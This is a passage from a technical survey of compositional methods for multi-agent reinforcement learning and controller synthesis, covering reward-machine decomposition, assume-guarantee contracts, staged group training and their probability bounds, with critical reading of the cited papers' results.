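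The values the agents learned in these experiments can't go into the formula either. The bounds require undiscounted values, which are success probabilities, but Neary and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.9, so guaranteed success 20 steps away has a value below 0.14. They reported how many steps the teams took rather than these probabilities, so the experiments don't test how tight the bounds are in practice.

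### Using knowledge about which sequences can occur

A split can fail the bisimilarity test because of a sequence of events that could never happen. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria et al., 2025) gives the example of two agents in a flooded building. Agent 1 must close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and agent 2 must go through the door and switch on a generator. If agent 2 switches on the generator before agent 1 closes the pipe, the team fails permanently. Agent 2 observes the door but not the pipe.

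In the order "door, generator, pipe", agent 1 does both its jobs and agent 2 waits for the door as instructed, so both subtasks are complete but the team has failed. The split therefore doesn't pass the strict test. But this order can't occur, because a one-way ramp leads from the pipe to the door, and agent 1 can't go back to the pipe once it has unlocked the door.

Corazza and colleagues let an expert state such facts in temporal logic, in this case "the pipe is never closed after the door is unlocked". They convert the statement into an automaton and compose it with both the team's task and the recombined subtasks. The relaxed test accepts the split if the two results are bisimilar. As long as the expert's statement is true, every sequence of events that can occur completes the team's task exactly when it completes all the subtasks, and the same probability bounds apply. They also prove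 that every split that passes the strict test also passes the relaxed one.

The split is sound only because of a fact about the building, as with the depot door that locks behind each robot, and somebody has to check that fact separately. Letting agent 2 observe the pipe would make the split exact without relying on the ramp, but it would require another communication link.

What if the fact is only very likely? Suppose that agent 1 manages to climb back up the ramp in a fraction ε of the runs. The team can now fail either because an agent fails or because the fact does, so one has to subtract ε from the lower bound:

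p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1) − ε ≤ P(team succeeds)

An expert who is unsure about a causal claim can still use it if there is a reliable upper limit on how often it fails.

The same kind of knowledge can shorten training. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, no later action can earn it a reward, so the program ends the episode and starts a new one. In 50 runs of the generator task, separate training converged in an order of magnitude fewer steps than a central learner. In a version of the buttons task, the central learner didn't converge within a million steps, though the comparison includes only two of its runs. Corazza and colleagues mostly compare separate training with central learning, so the advantage comes from both the split and the causal knowledge. The central learner also improved when it had the causal knowledge.

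### Generating the reward machine

Both of these methods start with a reward machine for the whole team, which somebody has to write. That person can easily leave out a case or put two events in the wrong order, and even a perfect split won't fix such a mistake. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) generates the machine from two simpler descriptions.

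The first is an abstract model of the environment, with coarse actions such as "move from X to Y" in place of individual movements. The second is the team's goal, written in a fragment of alternating-time temporal logic, a logic for stating what a group of agents can bring about together. A model checker searches the abstract model for a joint strategy that achieves the goal. The method turns this strategy into a reward machine for the team, then divides that machine into one per agent. The agents then learn separately how to carry out the coarse actions.

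Users can also include conditions that must hold throughout the task, which Neary and colleagues didn't consider. On benchmarks that included the buttons task and the ten-agent rendezvous, agents with generated machines learned about as efficiently as, or more efficiently than, agents with machines from earlier papers. The tests also included an environment with continuous positions and movements.

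With automation, errors can arise in the abstract model instead. If the model treats a corridor as passable when it isn't, the strategy may be correct in the model but impossible to carry out in the building. Varricchione and colleagues therefore state conditions under which agents can learn to perform each coarse action in the real environment. A machine built from one strategy also rewards only that way of reaching the goal, so it imposes a stronger requirement than the original, as choosing a single joint plan does.

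### Guarantees that don't depend on simulated teammates

Training with simulated signals assumes helpful teammates. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) instead trains each agent for the worst that its teammates might do within agreed limits. It divides a system into components that influence their neighbours. Each component has a contract like those of the cars in the platoon, here written as automata. The component trains as if in a game against its neighbours, which may do anything the contract's assumptions allow.

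The value of this game is the worst-case probability that the component can keep its side of the contract. The product of all the components' values is a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement. This bound is always at least as high as the one obtained by subtracting the sum of the failure probabilities from 1. For three components with values of 0.95, the product gives 0.857 and the sum gives 0.85. With values of 0.6, the product gives 0.216 and the sum gives 0.

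Multiplying worst-case probabilities mostly avoids the need to assume that components succeed or fail independently, which they rarely do when they affect one another. If a component keeps its guarantee with probability at least 0.95 whatever its neighbours do, that bound also holds in the runs where its neighbours succeed.

But multiplying the components' success probabilities requires the random events that affect each component to be independent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two robots gets the only working charger, and a robot without a charger fails. Each robot succeeds with probability 0.5, whatever the other chooses to do. The product is 0.25, yet the two robots never succeed together. The bound from the sum of the failure probabilities is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0, which is correct because it assumes nothing about how the failures are related.

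The worst-case approach lets one estimate the lower bound before the components run together, provided that the contracts are right and the learned values are accurate. But it can be too cautious. In the buttons task, an agent that may assume only that the red button activates "within 500 steps" has to be able to wait that long, even if its teammates usually need 40. Promising the agent a shorter wait would raise its value, but its teammates would have to meet a stricter guarantee, which may lower their values.

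## Groups that affect one another

Groups need contracts only when one group's behaviour can make another group's requirement harder to meet. It is worth checking for this first, because if no group affects another in this way, an engineer can design each group as if the others did not exist.

### Parts that control different variables

Finkbeiner and colleagues treat design as a game between a system and its environment. The environment sets the input variables, such as customers' requests, and the system sets the output variables, such as which robot responds. Under their condition for separate design, the parts must control different outputs and recombine into exactly the original specification, but they may read the same inputs.

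The proof covers both success and failure. If each part has a working program, the programs can run side by side without conflict because no two parts share an output. Together they meet the original specification because the parts recombine into it. If one part has no working program, the environment has a strategy that defeats every program for that part. The same strategy defeats every program for the whole, since the environment can ignore the other outputs, so the original specification is also impossible to meet. In a strengthened split, a part might fail only because the strengthening made its requirement too strict.

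Suppose one requirement is that a robot eventually recharges, and another is that a second robot answers every request. A specification that joins them with "and" can be split into one requirement per robot, but a specification that joins them with "or" can't. In the "or" case, each robot's projection allows any behavior, because the other robot might satisfy its own requirement, so the recombined specification also allows any behavior.

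The paper gives an exact method for finding such parts and a faster approximate one. The exact method translates the specification into an automaton and applies the projection test to each way of dividing the outputs. It finds every split, but the automata require too much computation as specifications grow. The approximate method instead rewrites the formula itself as a conjunction with as many conjuncts as possible, links two outputs whenever they occur in the same conjunct, and makes one sub-specification from each set of linked outputs. This took under 26 milliseconds on every benchmark. Of the 39 specifications that it could split, the synthesis tools BoSy and Strix solved nine and five more, respectively, than they could without the split.

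Oca, Hermo and Bolotov return to the same problem in *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems*. They call the work of Finkbeiner and colleagues the closest to their own, but point out that its exact method is impractical and its fast one doesn't always find the best split. They start from an algorithm by Antonio Iannopollo that runs the projection test using a model checker, a program that either proves a formula or returns a counterexample. The algorithm begins with one output. If the model checker returns a counterexample, the algorithm adds the outputs it involves and tries again.

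The groups that Iannopollo's algorithm returns are always valid, but they can be larger than necessary. Suppose that when a bell rings, robot 1 or robot 2 must respond at the next step, and when it doesn't ring, robot 3 or robot 4 must sweep the floor. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} are independent. But if the algorithm starts with robot 3, the counterexample may include unrelated differences in what robots 1 and 2 do, and the algorithm puts all four robots in one group. Oca and colleagues revise the algorithm so that no group it returns contains a smaller independent group.

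Testing outputs two at a time would miss some dependencies. Suppose that either robot 1 must lift a crate alone or robots 2 and 3 must lift it together. All three robots belong in one group, but robots 2 and 3 look independent when tested as a pair, because any combination of their actions is acceptable when robot 1 lifts the crate.

A specification with no independent parts may still be divisible by time, as with the one-lane bridge. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis Using Mode Decomposition* (2023) splits a safety specification into modes of operation and runs their solutions one after another. The paper proves that the whole is realisable if all the parts are.

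All these methods assume that a program sets its outputs directly. A robot can't set its position directly, because another robot may be in the way. So two groups that share a corridor, a road or a pipe can interfere with each other even when their requirements have no variables in common.

### Contracts and how they combine

An assume-guarantee contract for a group is a pair of sets of joint behaviours, A (the assumption) and G (the guarantee). The group meets its contract if every joint behaviour that can occur and lies in A also lies in G. Outside A, the contract requires nothing. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, are a standard source for the theory, which has two basic operations:

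- *Refinement* compares two contracts. One refines another if it assumes no more and promises no less. "Reach the depot within 8 minutes if the door opens within 5" refines "reach the depot within 10 minutes if the door opens within 2".
- *Composition* combines several contracts into the strongest one that a team is sure to meet when each group meets its own. The composed guarantee is that every group meets its contract. The composed assumption covers the behaviours on which all the groups' assumptions hold, plus those on which some group breaks its contract. Adding the latter costs nothing, because they can't occur if every group meets its contract.

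A team requirement is a contract with no assumption, because the team has to meet the requirement whatever happens. Kanno and colleagues therefore call a set of group contracts correct if their composition refines the team's contract.

Suppose two groups of robots work in neighbouring aisles, and a jam in one aisle can spill over into the other. Group A promises to keep its aisle clear, provided that aisle B stays clear. Group B makes the same promise in return. It seems to follow that both aisles stay clear, but it doesn't:

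| Aisle A | Aisle B | Does group A meet its contract? | Does group B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Yes | Yes |
| Clear | Jammed | Yes | No |
| Jammed | Clear | No | Yes |
| Jammed | Jammed | Yes | Yes |

When both aisles jam, neither group has broken its contract, because each can blame the other. The composed contract guarantees clear aisles unless both jam, so it does not rule out both jamming.

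### Keeping a promise one step longer

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) examines when it is safe to rely on mutually dependent requirements like these. In its example, two processes each repeatedly copy the other's variable, and both variables start at 0. Suppose each process is required to keep its variable at 0 always, provided that the other's is always 0. Both variables then stay at 0. Now suppose each process is required to make its variable eventually equal 1, provided that the other's eventually does. Each process meets this requirement, but both variables stay at 0 forever.

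"Always 0" is a safety property, so it can only fail at an identifiable moment. The first process to change its variable would do so while the other variable was still 0, so the other process's behavior could not justify the change. A failure of "eventually 1" doesn't occur at any particular moment, and Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

Their remedy is to require each group to keep its guarantee at least one step longer than its assumption holds. In full, if A holds forever then so must G, and

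for every n ≥ 0, if A holds for the first n steps, then G holds for the first n + 1

In the aisle example, the rule applies first at n = 0. Nothing has happened yet, so neither assumption has failed and both aisles must be clear at step 1. Each assumption has now held for one step, so both aisles must be clear at step 2, and so on for as long as the robots run.

The extra step is needed because, if each group only had to keep its promise for as long as the other did, both aisles could jam at step 5 without either group violating that rule. Both assumptions and both guarantees would have held up to step 4. The weaker rule is enough only if no single step can break both promises, for example because the groups take turns to move.

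A plain "if A, then G" is even looser. Abadi and Lamport point out that a group can break its guarantee G first and still satisfy this requirement if the other group later violates A. They argue that forbidding this excludes no real design, because a group could take advantage of it only by predicting that the others would fail. Proving that a particular controller follows the stricter rule is harder. According to Kanno and colleagues, systematic ways to build such controllers exist only for restricted classes of signal temporal logic formulas.

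A deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property, so the rule applies. Suppose each copying process has to make its variable 1 by step 10. If both variables are still 0 at step 9, neither promise is broken yet, so the rule requires each process to reach 1 at step 10 without waiting for the other. Copying a 0 doesn't do that, so checking each process separately reveals the fault.

The rule also lets engineers replace the parts of a system one at a time. One of Abadi and Lamport's examples is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process changes only a, and the other changes only b. Suppose somebody rewrites the first process so that it copies b and then subtracts the copy from a. This goes wrong if b changes between the two steps, so the new version must assume that b stays the same while a is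 larger. The second process's original specification guarantees this, because it allows b to change only when b is larger. The same argument applies to rewriting the second process.

Abadi and Lamport's Decomposition Theorem shows that this reasoning can be valid, although it looks circular because each original specification helps to justify replacing the other process. The theorem applies if the assumptions follow from the safety parts of the original specifications, and if each new version behaves like the original for at least one step after its assumption fails. Nobody then has to analyse the two rewritten processes together. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mutual obligations in a similar way for agents that are still learning.

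Because continuous time has no "next step", *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) requires the guarantee to hold for some positive time δ longer than the assumption, with the same δ throughout a run. If δ could shrink, the period covered by the guarantee might grow by half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, without ever exceeding one second.

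The ordinary kind of contract is enough when the groups don't depend on one another in a cycle. If group A affects B and B affects C, but no group affects an earlier one, one can establish A's promise first, then B's and then C's. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) likewise concludes that, in systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, contracts without the extra margin are sufficient for components in a chain but generally not for components in a feedback loop.

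### Which plain contracts are correct

Kanno and colleagues place no conditions on the controllers. They ask which contracts are correct when a broken assumption releases a group from its promise for the whole run.

In this model, every agent has its own requirement, and the team requirement is that all the agents meet theirs. Each agent may make assumptions about the neighbours that physically affect it. A group keeps its members' assumptions about outsiders and drops the ones they made about each other. The group's contract is that every member meets its own requirement if the outsiders behave as assumed.

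An assumption is *breakable* if the neighbour is able to violate it. For example, a neighbour can break "your pump runs at no more than half power" but not "your pump runs at no more than full power". Now draw an arrow from group D to group C whenever C makes a breakable assumption about an agent in D. For a given partition, the contracts are correct exactly when both of these conditions hold:

1. Every assumption about an agent follows from that agent's own requirement.
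2. The arrows don't form a cycle.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose every group meets its contract, but one of C's assumptions about an agent in D fails. By condition 1, that agent has also failed its own requirement. Since D still met its contract, one of D's own assumptions must have failed too. The same reasoning applies to the group responsible for that failure, and so on. Because the team has finitely many groups, this chain must eventually return to a group already in it. The arrows then form a cycle, which condition 2 rules out. So no assumption fails, and every group must keep its promise.

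Both conditions are also necessary. Without condition 1, an agent could meet its own requirement and still break a neighbour's assumption. This would release the neighbour's group, whose members could then fail their requirements without anyone breaking a contract. Without condition 2, each group in the cycle could break the next group's assumption, as in the two aisles. Earlier work had shown that the conditions are sufficient, and the theorem's new result is that they are necessary.

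"Necessary" here refers to what the contracts alone guarantee. The proof combines any possible behaviour of one agent with any possible behaviour of another, even if the physics of the system rules out the combination. A cycle therefore doesn't mean that a particular team will fail. The two processes that promise "always 0" form a cycle and are safe, but proving this requires more than the contracts, such as the fact that each process keeps its promise one step longer.

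### Regrouping agents without a new proof

An engineer may want to change the groups later, perhaps to save computing time or to meet a training method's minimum group size. If condition 1 holds for the agents individually, it holds for every partition, but condition 2 can fail after regrouping even when the agents' own assumptions haven't changed.

Suppose four agents form a ring in which agent 1 affects agent 2, 2 affects 3, 3 affects 4, and 4 affects 1. Agent 2 makes a breakable assumption about agent 1, and agent 4 makes one about agent 3.

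| Groups | Arrows between groups | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1 → 2 and 3 → 4 | Yes |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | None | Yes |
| {2,3}, {4,1} | One in each direction | No |

The last partition fails because each group makes its promise as a unit. If agent 1 breaks agent 2's assumption, it releases the whole group {2,3} from its promise, even though agent 3 assumed nothing about agent 1. Agent 3 may then break agent 4's assumption, which releases agent 1. So larger groups, which usually make planning less cautious, can also make a correct set of contracts incorrect.

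Kanno and colleagues prove that if condition 1 holds for the individual agents, the contracts are correct for every partition unless the agents can form two separate groups, each containing an agent that makes a breakable assumption about an agent in the other. Agents can form a group only if physical influences connect them. Longer cycles need no separate check, because merging all but one of the groups in a cycle leaves two such groups.

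Looking for this pattern requires a list of every breakable assumption in the network. The paper also gives a simpler test. It is enough that only one agent makes breakable assumptions, or that all of them are about one agent. In the first case every arrow ends at that agent's group, and in the second every arrow starts at that agent's group, so no cycle can form.

In a one-way ring, the simpler rule is also necessary, because for any two breakable assumptions, one can cut the ring into two groups that each depend on the other, as in the last row of the table. In other networks, the rule can be stricter than needed. For example, in a platoon where each car affects only the car ahead and makes assumptions only about the car behind, all the arrows point forwards, so groups of adjacent cars can't form a cycle, however many cars make assumptions.

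### Where to draw the boundaries

The simulated ring of twelve pumps and tanks follows the simpler rule. Each agent's pump feeds its own upper tank and the next agent's, and each upper tank drains into a lower one. For 300 seconds, each agent must keep its upper tank within 8 units of the normal level if its limits are loose, or within 5 if they are strict. Each agent must also keep its lower tank above a minimum level for 100 seconds in a row, starting within the first 200 seconds.

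Only one assumption in the simulation can be broken. Agent 1 assumes that agent 12 keeps its pump voltage within 1 of the normal setting, but agent 12 can move it up to 1.5 away. Agent 12's own requirement includes the same limit of 1, so condition 1 holds. Agent 1 can guarantee its requirement without joining a larger group only because it makes this assumption.

To plan, a group chooses a course for its water levels and calculates how far the pumps outside the group could push the levels off that course. The margin is what remains between the worst case and the limits. In a one-way ring, each group has just one agent that receives water from outside, and whether that agent has strict limits accounts for every result:

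| Groups | Agents receiving water from outside | Those with strict limits | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 single agents | All | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12 | −2.18 |
| 3 groups of four | 1, 5, 9 | 9 | −1.76 |
| 2 groups of six | 1, 7 | None | +1.24 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8,9}, {10,11,12} | 1, 5, 7, 10 | None | +0.82 |
| The whole network | None | None | +2.83 |

Of the three equal groups of four, only {9,10,11,12} failed, because agent 9 has strict limits and receives water from agent 8. The groups of six succeeded because their boundaries happen to fall just before agents 1 and 7, which have loose limits. The tailored partition has a boundary before each of the four agents with loose limits, so any further cut would fall just before an agent with strict limits.

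These results suggest placing boundaries where the agents on the receiving side can best tolerate disturbance, and letting those boundaries determine the group sizes. The planning problem has 127 yes-or-no variables per agent, so its size grows in proportion to the group, but going from six agents to twelve made the computation take almost six times as long. Larger groups may still be worth the extra time if the tailored partition's margin of 0.82 is too small.

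Good boundaries will usually be harder to find than in this simulation. In a one-way ring, only one agent in a group is exposed, however large the group is. In a warehouse laid out as a grid, a three-by-three block of robots has eight of its nine robots on the edge, so it may be impossible to keep every robot with strict limits away from a boundary.

The tanks also have no joint tasks, since each agent's requirement concerns only its own tanks and pump. If a requirement links two agents, separating them means splitting that requirement. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* avoids this by first grouping agents that share a task. In its example, agents 1 and 2 must stay within a distance of 3 from each other, agent 2 must visit one place, and agent 3 must stay near another place. The groups are therefore {1,2} and {3}, and contracts deal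 with any physical influence between the groups.

### Requirements that a team can meet to a degree

The requirements so far have been either met or violated. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) extends contracts to requirements with a score between 0 and 1. The aim is then to achieve the best score that the environment allows.

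In their example, two transport vehicles and a camera vehicle serve a construction site. Half of the team's score comes from a shared requirement that the camera vehicle and at least one transport vehicle respond promptly to every call. Each vehicle's own requirement contributes a sixth. A transport vehicle scores 1 on its own requirement if it regularly spends two steps in a row at the base and never travels in bad weather. It scores ½ if it makes those stays but travels in bad weather, and 0 if it stops making them.

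If the calls and the bad weather never stop, the best possible team score is 5/6. The team can reach it in three ways:

| Transport 1 | Transport 2 | Camera | Shared requirement | How the transport vehicles divide the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | Both travel in bad weather |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Vehicle 1 gives up its stays at the base |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Vehicle 2 gives up its stays at the base |

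The vehicles have to agree on one of these divisions, or each might leave the calls to the other. The contract therefore lists the permitted divisions for each team score, along with the vehicles' assumptions and guarantees. A vehicle must do its part in a permitted division if the other vehicles' behaviour makes one possible, and otherwise must do as well as it can on its own requirement. A vehicle has no obligations under the contract if the others break its assumptions.

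Dewes and Dimitrova prove that if every vehicle meets such a contract, the team achieves the best score available. The proof relies on the shared requirement being a safety property, the same condition that makes mutual promises sound in Abadi and Lamport's work. Dewes and Dimitrova also prove that every team with the best available score meets some contract of this kind. But the contract constructed in that proof prescribes each agent's exact program, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a contract simpler than the finished team.

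After replacing one vehicle's program, an engineer only has to check that vehicle against the contract. If it passes, the guarantee for the whole team still holds. The team may still achieve the best score even if the vehicle fails, because the contract can restrict a vehicle more than the team requirement does.

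## Forming groups of a minimum size and training on them in stages

Contracts specify what each group must achieve, but they don't provide policies that achieve it. Eappen and Jagannathan have agents learn such policies by trial and error, practising a team requirement first in small groups and then in larger merged groups, normally until the whole team practises together. They call this MA-Dec scaling, after their property MA-Decomposable, by which the team's success implies the groups' success.

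### Filling the groups in order

The grouping routine takes a numbered list of N agents and a minimum group size g:

1. If g is larger than N, put everyone in one group and stop.
2. Otherwise, set the number of groups, J, to N/g rounded down.
3. Go through the agents in order, filling one group after another with g agents each.
4. On reaching group J, put all the remaining agents in it.

In the paper's example, ten agents start with g = 2, and g doubles from stage to stage:

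| Stage | g | J | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {9,10} |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8,9,10} |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | The whole team |

The last group absorbs the remainder, so it can have up to 2g − 1 agents.

This description is a better guide for implementing the routine than the printed pseudocode. Read literally, the pseudocode opens a new group when the current one is full but doesn't add the current agent to it. With g = 2, agents 3, 6 and 9 would belong to no group, and agent 10 would be alone. Eappen and Jagannathan's figure has five groups at this stage, so the omission is clearly a slip.

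The paper's formula for the number of stages, ⌊log_f(N) − log_f(k)⌋, also disagrees with the figure. Here k is the starting group size and f is the factor by which the group size g grows. For N = 10, k = 2 and f = 2, the formula gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32, which rounds down to two stages, but the figure shows three. The formula gives the number of enlargements, which is one less than the number of stages.

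### One partition out of 17,722

There are many other ways to form the groups. *Set partitions without singletons*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives 17,722 partitions of ten items into groups of at least two, including the single group of ten. Of these, 945 consist of five pairs, and 210 consist of a group of four and a group of six. With g = 2, the routine always uses the same partition and assigns agents to groups by their numbering.

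The numbering makes little difference if the agents are interchangeable. Eappen and Jagannathan assume that all agents have the same possible states and actions, and if the task also treats them alike, there is no reason to prefer one pairing over another. Careful numbering may help when the agents differ. In the simulated ring of pumps and tanks, the position of the group boundaries determined whether groups of four could meet their requirements. In a platoon numbered from front to back, cars 4 and 5 are neighbours but would not train together until the last stage.

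One useful property of the routine is that each stage's partition refines the next, so agents that have trained together are never separated. At minimum size g, the routine puts a boundary between groups after every multiple of g, provided at least g agents remain. The next stage's boundaries fall after multiples of 2g with at least 2g agents remaining, so each was already a boundary. In the example, the boundaries come after agents 2, 4, 6 and 8, then only after agent 4, and then nowhere.

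Suppose φ is MA-Distributive, so that whenever it holds for a group it also holds for every smaller group inside it. Writing φ_g for "every group at minimum size g meets φ", nesting gives

φ₈ ⇒ φ₄ ⇒ φ₂

and for ten agents φ₈ is φ itself. A policy that solves a later stage therefore also solves the earlier ones, and no stage requires the agents to unlearn a solution that the final task still needs. In an appendix, Eappen and Jagannathan use this chain to explain why the method should work. MA-Decomposable would not be enough for it, because that property promises only that φ implies φ_k for some k, and says nothing about whether φ₄ implies φ₂.

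Nesting makes the group sizes less even. Two groups of five would be easier to train than groups of four and six, since the largest group would have far fewer joint states. But five is odd, so a group of five would have to split a pair. Robots 5 and 6 could then gather with their new groups at different times and no longer meet each other.

### From pairs to the whole team

At each stage, every group trains on φ without regard to the agents outside it. The policies start from the parameters they had at the end of the previous stage. When all the groups satisfy φ to a chosen standard, the program enlarges the groups.

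The program's scoring of a joint gathering may explain why pairs learn it more easily. The score depends on the largest distance between any robot and its target. If nine of ten robots move closer and the farthest one doesn't, the score stays the same, so the nine get no credit for moving closer. In a pair, each robot's movements change the score much more often. A robot that has practised in a pair can already find the gathering point and wait there before it joins nine others.

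Success has an awkward consequence, which is that it moves the agents to a harder stage where they may earn less. To offset this, Eappen and Jagannathan add a bonus that grows with the stage number i:

reward at stage i = i × (2D + 1)C + ordinary reward

D is the length of the longest path through the task monitor, and C is the largest absolute value that the monitor's score for partial progress can take. For a monitor with D = 2, each new stage adds a bonus of 5C, which is the gap between the worst ordinary reward for an unfinished run and the lowest reward for a finished run. So even the worst run at stage 2 gets as much reward as a barely successful run at stage 1. Within a stage, every run of the same length gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't favour one policy over another. Each policy also receives the current stage number as an input.

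### Waiting and voting at a branch

Some requirements let the team choose between alternatives, and separately trained groups may choose differently. The agents sometimes have to agree on a choice well before they do anything together. In one of the paper's examples, the robots must either each visit P and then all gather at Q, or each visit P′ and then all gather at Q′. The robots visit P or P′ individually, but they must all choose the same one, because otherwise some will wait at Q for others that are waiting at Q′.

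Eappen and Jagannathan deal with this by marking certain states of the task monitor as *synchronisation states*, including every state from which the next step is joint. Also marking every state where the task branches is always sufficient, and the paper has a refinement that marks fewer states. An agent that reaches a synchronisation state waits until all the others are in the same state, and then they all take the transition that wins a majority vote.

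The policies use only local information, but after training the agents still have to communicate to vote, and they need information about the whole team's state to tell whether a joint step is complete. The voting rule also needs a tie-breaker, because two pairs that learned opposite branches will split two against two when they merge. Since every agent waits for all the others, one robot that breaks down can hold up the whole team.

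In experiments with three agents, the policies depended heavily on access to the monitor's state. On four navigation tasks, the full method scored between 97.31 and 99.62 out of 100. With the same rewards but without that access, the policies scored 0 on three tasks and 71.94 on the other.

### The 2022 results

The scaling experiments used simulated robots in a two-dimensional plane, with 500 steps per run. Training began with pairs, and the group size then doubled. The table compares MA-Dec scaling with training the whole team from the start, and with a central learner that has one monitor for all the robots.

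| Task | Agents | In stages | Whole team from the start | Central learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot visits a point, then all gather at two points in turn | 6 | 94.09 | 0 | 0 |
| All gather at two points in turn | 10 | 97.03 | 72.30 | 99.28 |

These scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they are not probabilities of success. A team could score 72.30 by usually completing the whole task, or by regularly completing most of it and then failing. The scores therefore can't be used in the bounds that combine the agents' success probabilities.

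Six agents need only two stages, pairs and then the whole team, because at g = 4 there is room for just one group. Training in pairs first raised their score from 0 to 94.09. Three agents had done well on the same task without stages, scoring 97.59 with separate monitors and 96.81 with central learning. The growth in monitor states can't fully explain why six agents scored 0 without stages, because the version with separate monitors avoids that growth and scored 0 as well.

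On the ten-agent task, staging helped considerably, but the central learner did slightly better. Every step of that task is joint, so a central monitor stays small. Two tasks in one simple environment are not much to generalise from, and neither required the robots to avoid one another.

### Why the whole-team stage carries the weight

The groups' success is necessary but not sufficient for the team's, so every group can succeed in every run at stage 2 while the team always fails. For example, the group of four and the group of six might gather at different times in every run.

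Collisions would pose the same difficulty. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 24 of those pairs first train together in the last stage. Stopping after stage 2 to save computing time would therefore leave no evidence about those 24 pairs.

The early stages can make learning faster, but only runs of the whole team can show that the learning worked. MA-Dec scaling provides better starting policies for joint training, which is still necessary.

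However, the routine doesn't always reach a whole-team stage. If twelve agents start in pairs and the group size triples at each stage, the sizes are 2 and 6. The next size, 18, is too large, so training ends with two groups of six. Doubling avoids this because the last g is always more than half of N, which leaves room for only one group. With a larger factor, the routine should include a final stage for the whole team.

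### Larger teams with timed tasks and collision avoidance

*Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) addresses collisions and teams of up to 32 agents. Its team requirement is simpler in that it contains no joint tasks. Each agent has its own timed task, such as visiting A, B and C in successive time windows, and no two agents may collide. The requirement therefore splits exactly into one task per agent and one separation requirement per pair of agents.

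Meeting all the parts at once is still hard, since an agent that swerves around another may be late or block a third. Planning all the paths jointly soon becomes too slow. An earlier joint planner adds variables for each pair of agents, and the number per pair grows with the square of the number of path segments. It took 292 seconds to plan for three agents that each visited two places in order, and with five agents it had not finished after 50 minutes.

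The 2025 method uses a planner and a separate controller:

- The planner takes in the starting positions of all the agents through a graph neural network, a type of network that passes information between nearby agents. It then gives each agent a list of waypoints.
- The controller, trained beforehand, steers each agent towards its next waypoint while keeping it clear of anything within sensor range.

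In training, the planner loses reward if its waypoints violate the timed task or if the controller can't follow them closely. This encourages routes that leave room to swerve, but they are slower. With eight agents, they often took about twice as many steps as the comparison planner's routes.

That planner, STLPY, plans for each agent separately, and its agents used the same collision-avoiding controller. The table gives success rates for simulated cars, where success means completing the task without a collision.

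| Task | 8 agents, new planner | 8 agents, STLPY | 32 agents, new planner | 32 agents, STLPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the goals of one of two rooms | 100% | 85% | 88.12% | 18.12% |
| Visit three places in any order | 100% | 95% | 84.38% | 53.75% |
| Patrol three places repeatedly | 100% | 80% | 85.62% | 38.75% |
| Visit three places in a fixed order | 95% | 97.5% | 66.88% | 59.38% |

An appendix lists 97.5% instead of 85.62% for the new planner's patrol with 32 agents, so small differences between these figures aren't very reliable.

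The success rates also seem to be percentages of agents, not of teams. Eappen and colleagues report 30 random starts per experiment, so a success rate for whole teams would be a multiple of 1/30, and 88.12% isn't. It does match 141 out of 160, and 160 is the number of agents in five teams of 32. If 88% of the agents succeed, almost four out of 32 fail in an average run, and the team requirement may hold in few runs or even none.

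Two features of the evaluation matter if the method is used in a safety argument. First, the evaluation stops counting an agent's collisions once the agent has completed its plan, because agents that finish near the same goal would otherwise block it. Second, the time windows refer to positions in the list of waypoints, and an agent moves on to its next waypoint only after reaching the current one, so a delayed agent can still count as on time. Different agents' schedules can therefore drift apart, which would disrupt any planned meeting between them. The paper leaves synchronised plans to future work and acknowledges that extending the method to joint tasks would not be straightforward.

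Considering all the starting positions together helped on the fixed-order task, where removing the graph network lowered the success rate from 95% to 70% with eight agents and from 66.88% to 47.5% with 32. On the task where the order was free, the simpler planner without the network did just as well, and somewhat better with 32 agents. On the two-room task, even crude coordination was enough for a small team. When eight agents all followed one common plan from STLPY, 100% succeeded, compared with 85% when each had its own. The common plan reduced the number of crossing paths, but it led to more collisions on long patrols.

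### Recombining policies that agents learned separately

A team's goal may change after training. Traffic signals, for example, might have to favour short queues at rush hour and high speeds at night. Retraining for every goal takes a lot of computation, so some researchers store several trained policies and let each agent pick whichever suits the new goal. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) examine when this is safe, meaning that the recombined team never does worse than the best stored policy.

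The stored information is a set of *successor features*, the expected future totals of quantities such as queue length and speed under a given policy. Given the weights for a new goal, an agent can take a weighted sum of these totals to find how well each stored policy would serve that goal, without trying the policy out. For a single agent, a theorem guarantees that choosing the best-scoring action at every step is safe in this sense.

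For a team in which each agent chooses by itself, Zhao and Li prove that two requirements together are sufficient:

- *Selection alignment*: the best joint actions must be exactly the combinations of individually best actions. This is the same condition that a partition must meet to give an exact split.
- *Value validity*: the stored values must still be correct when the teammates change what they do.

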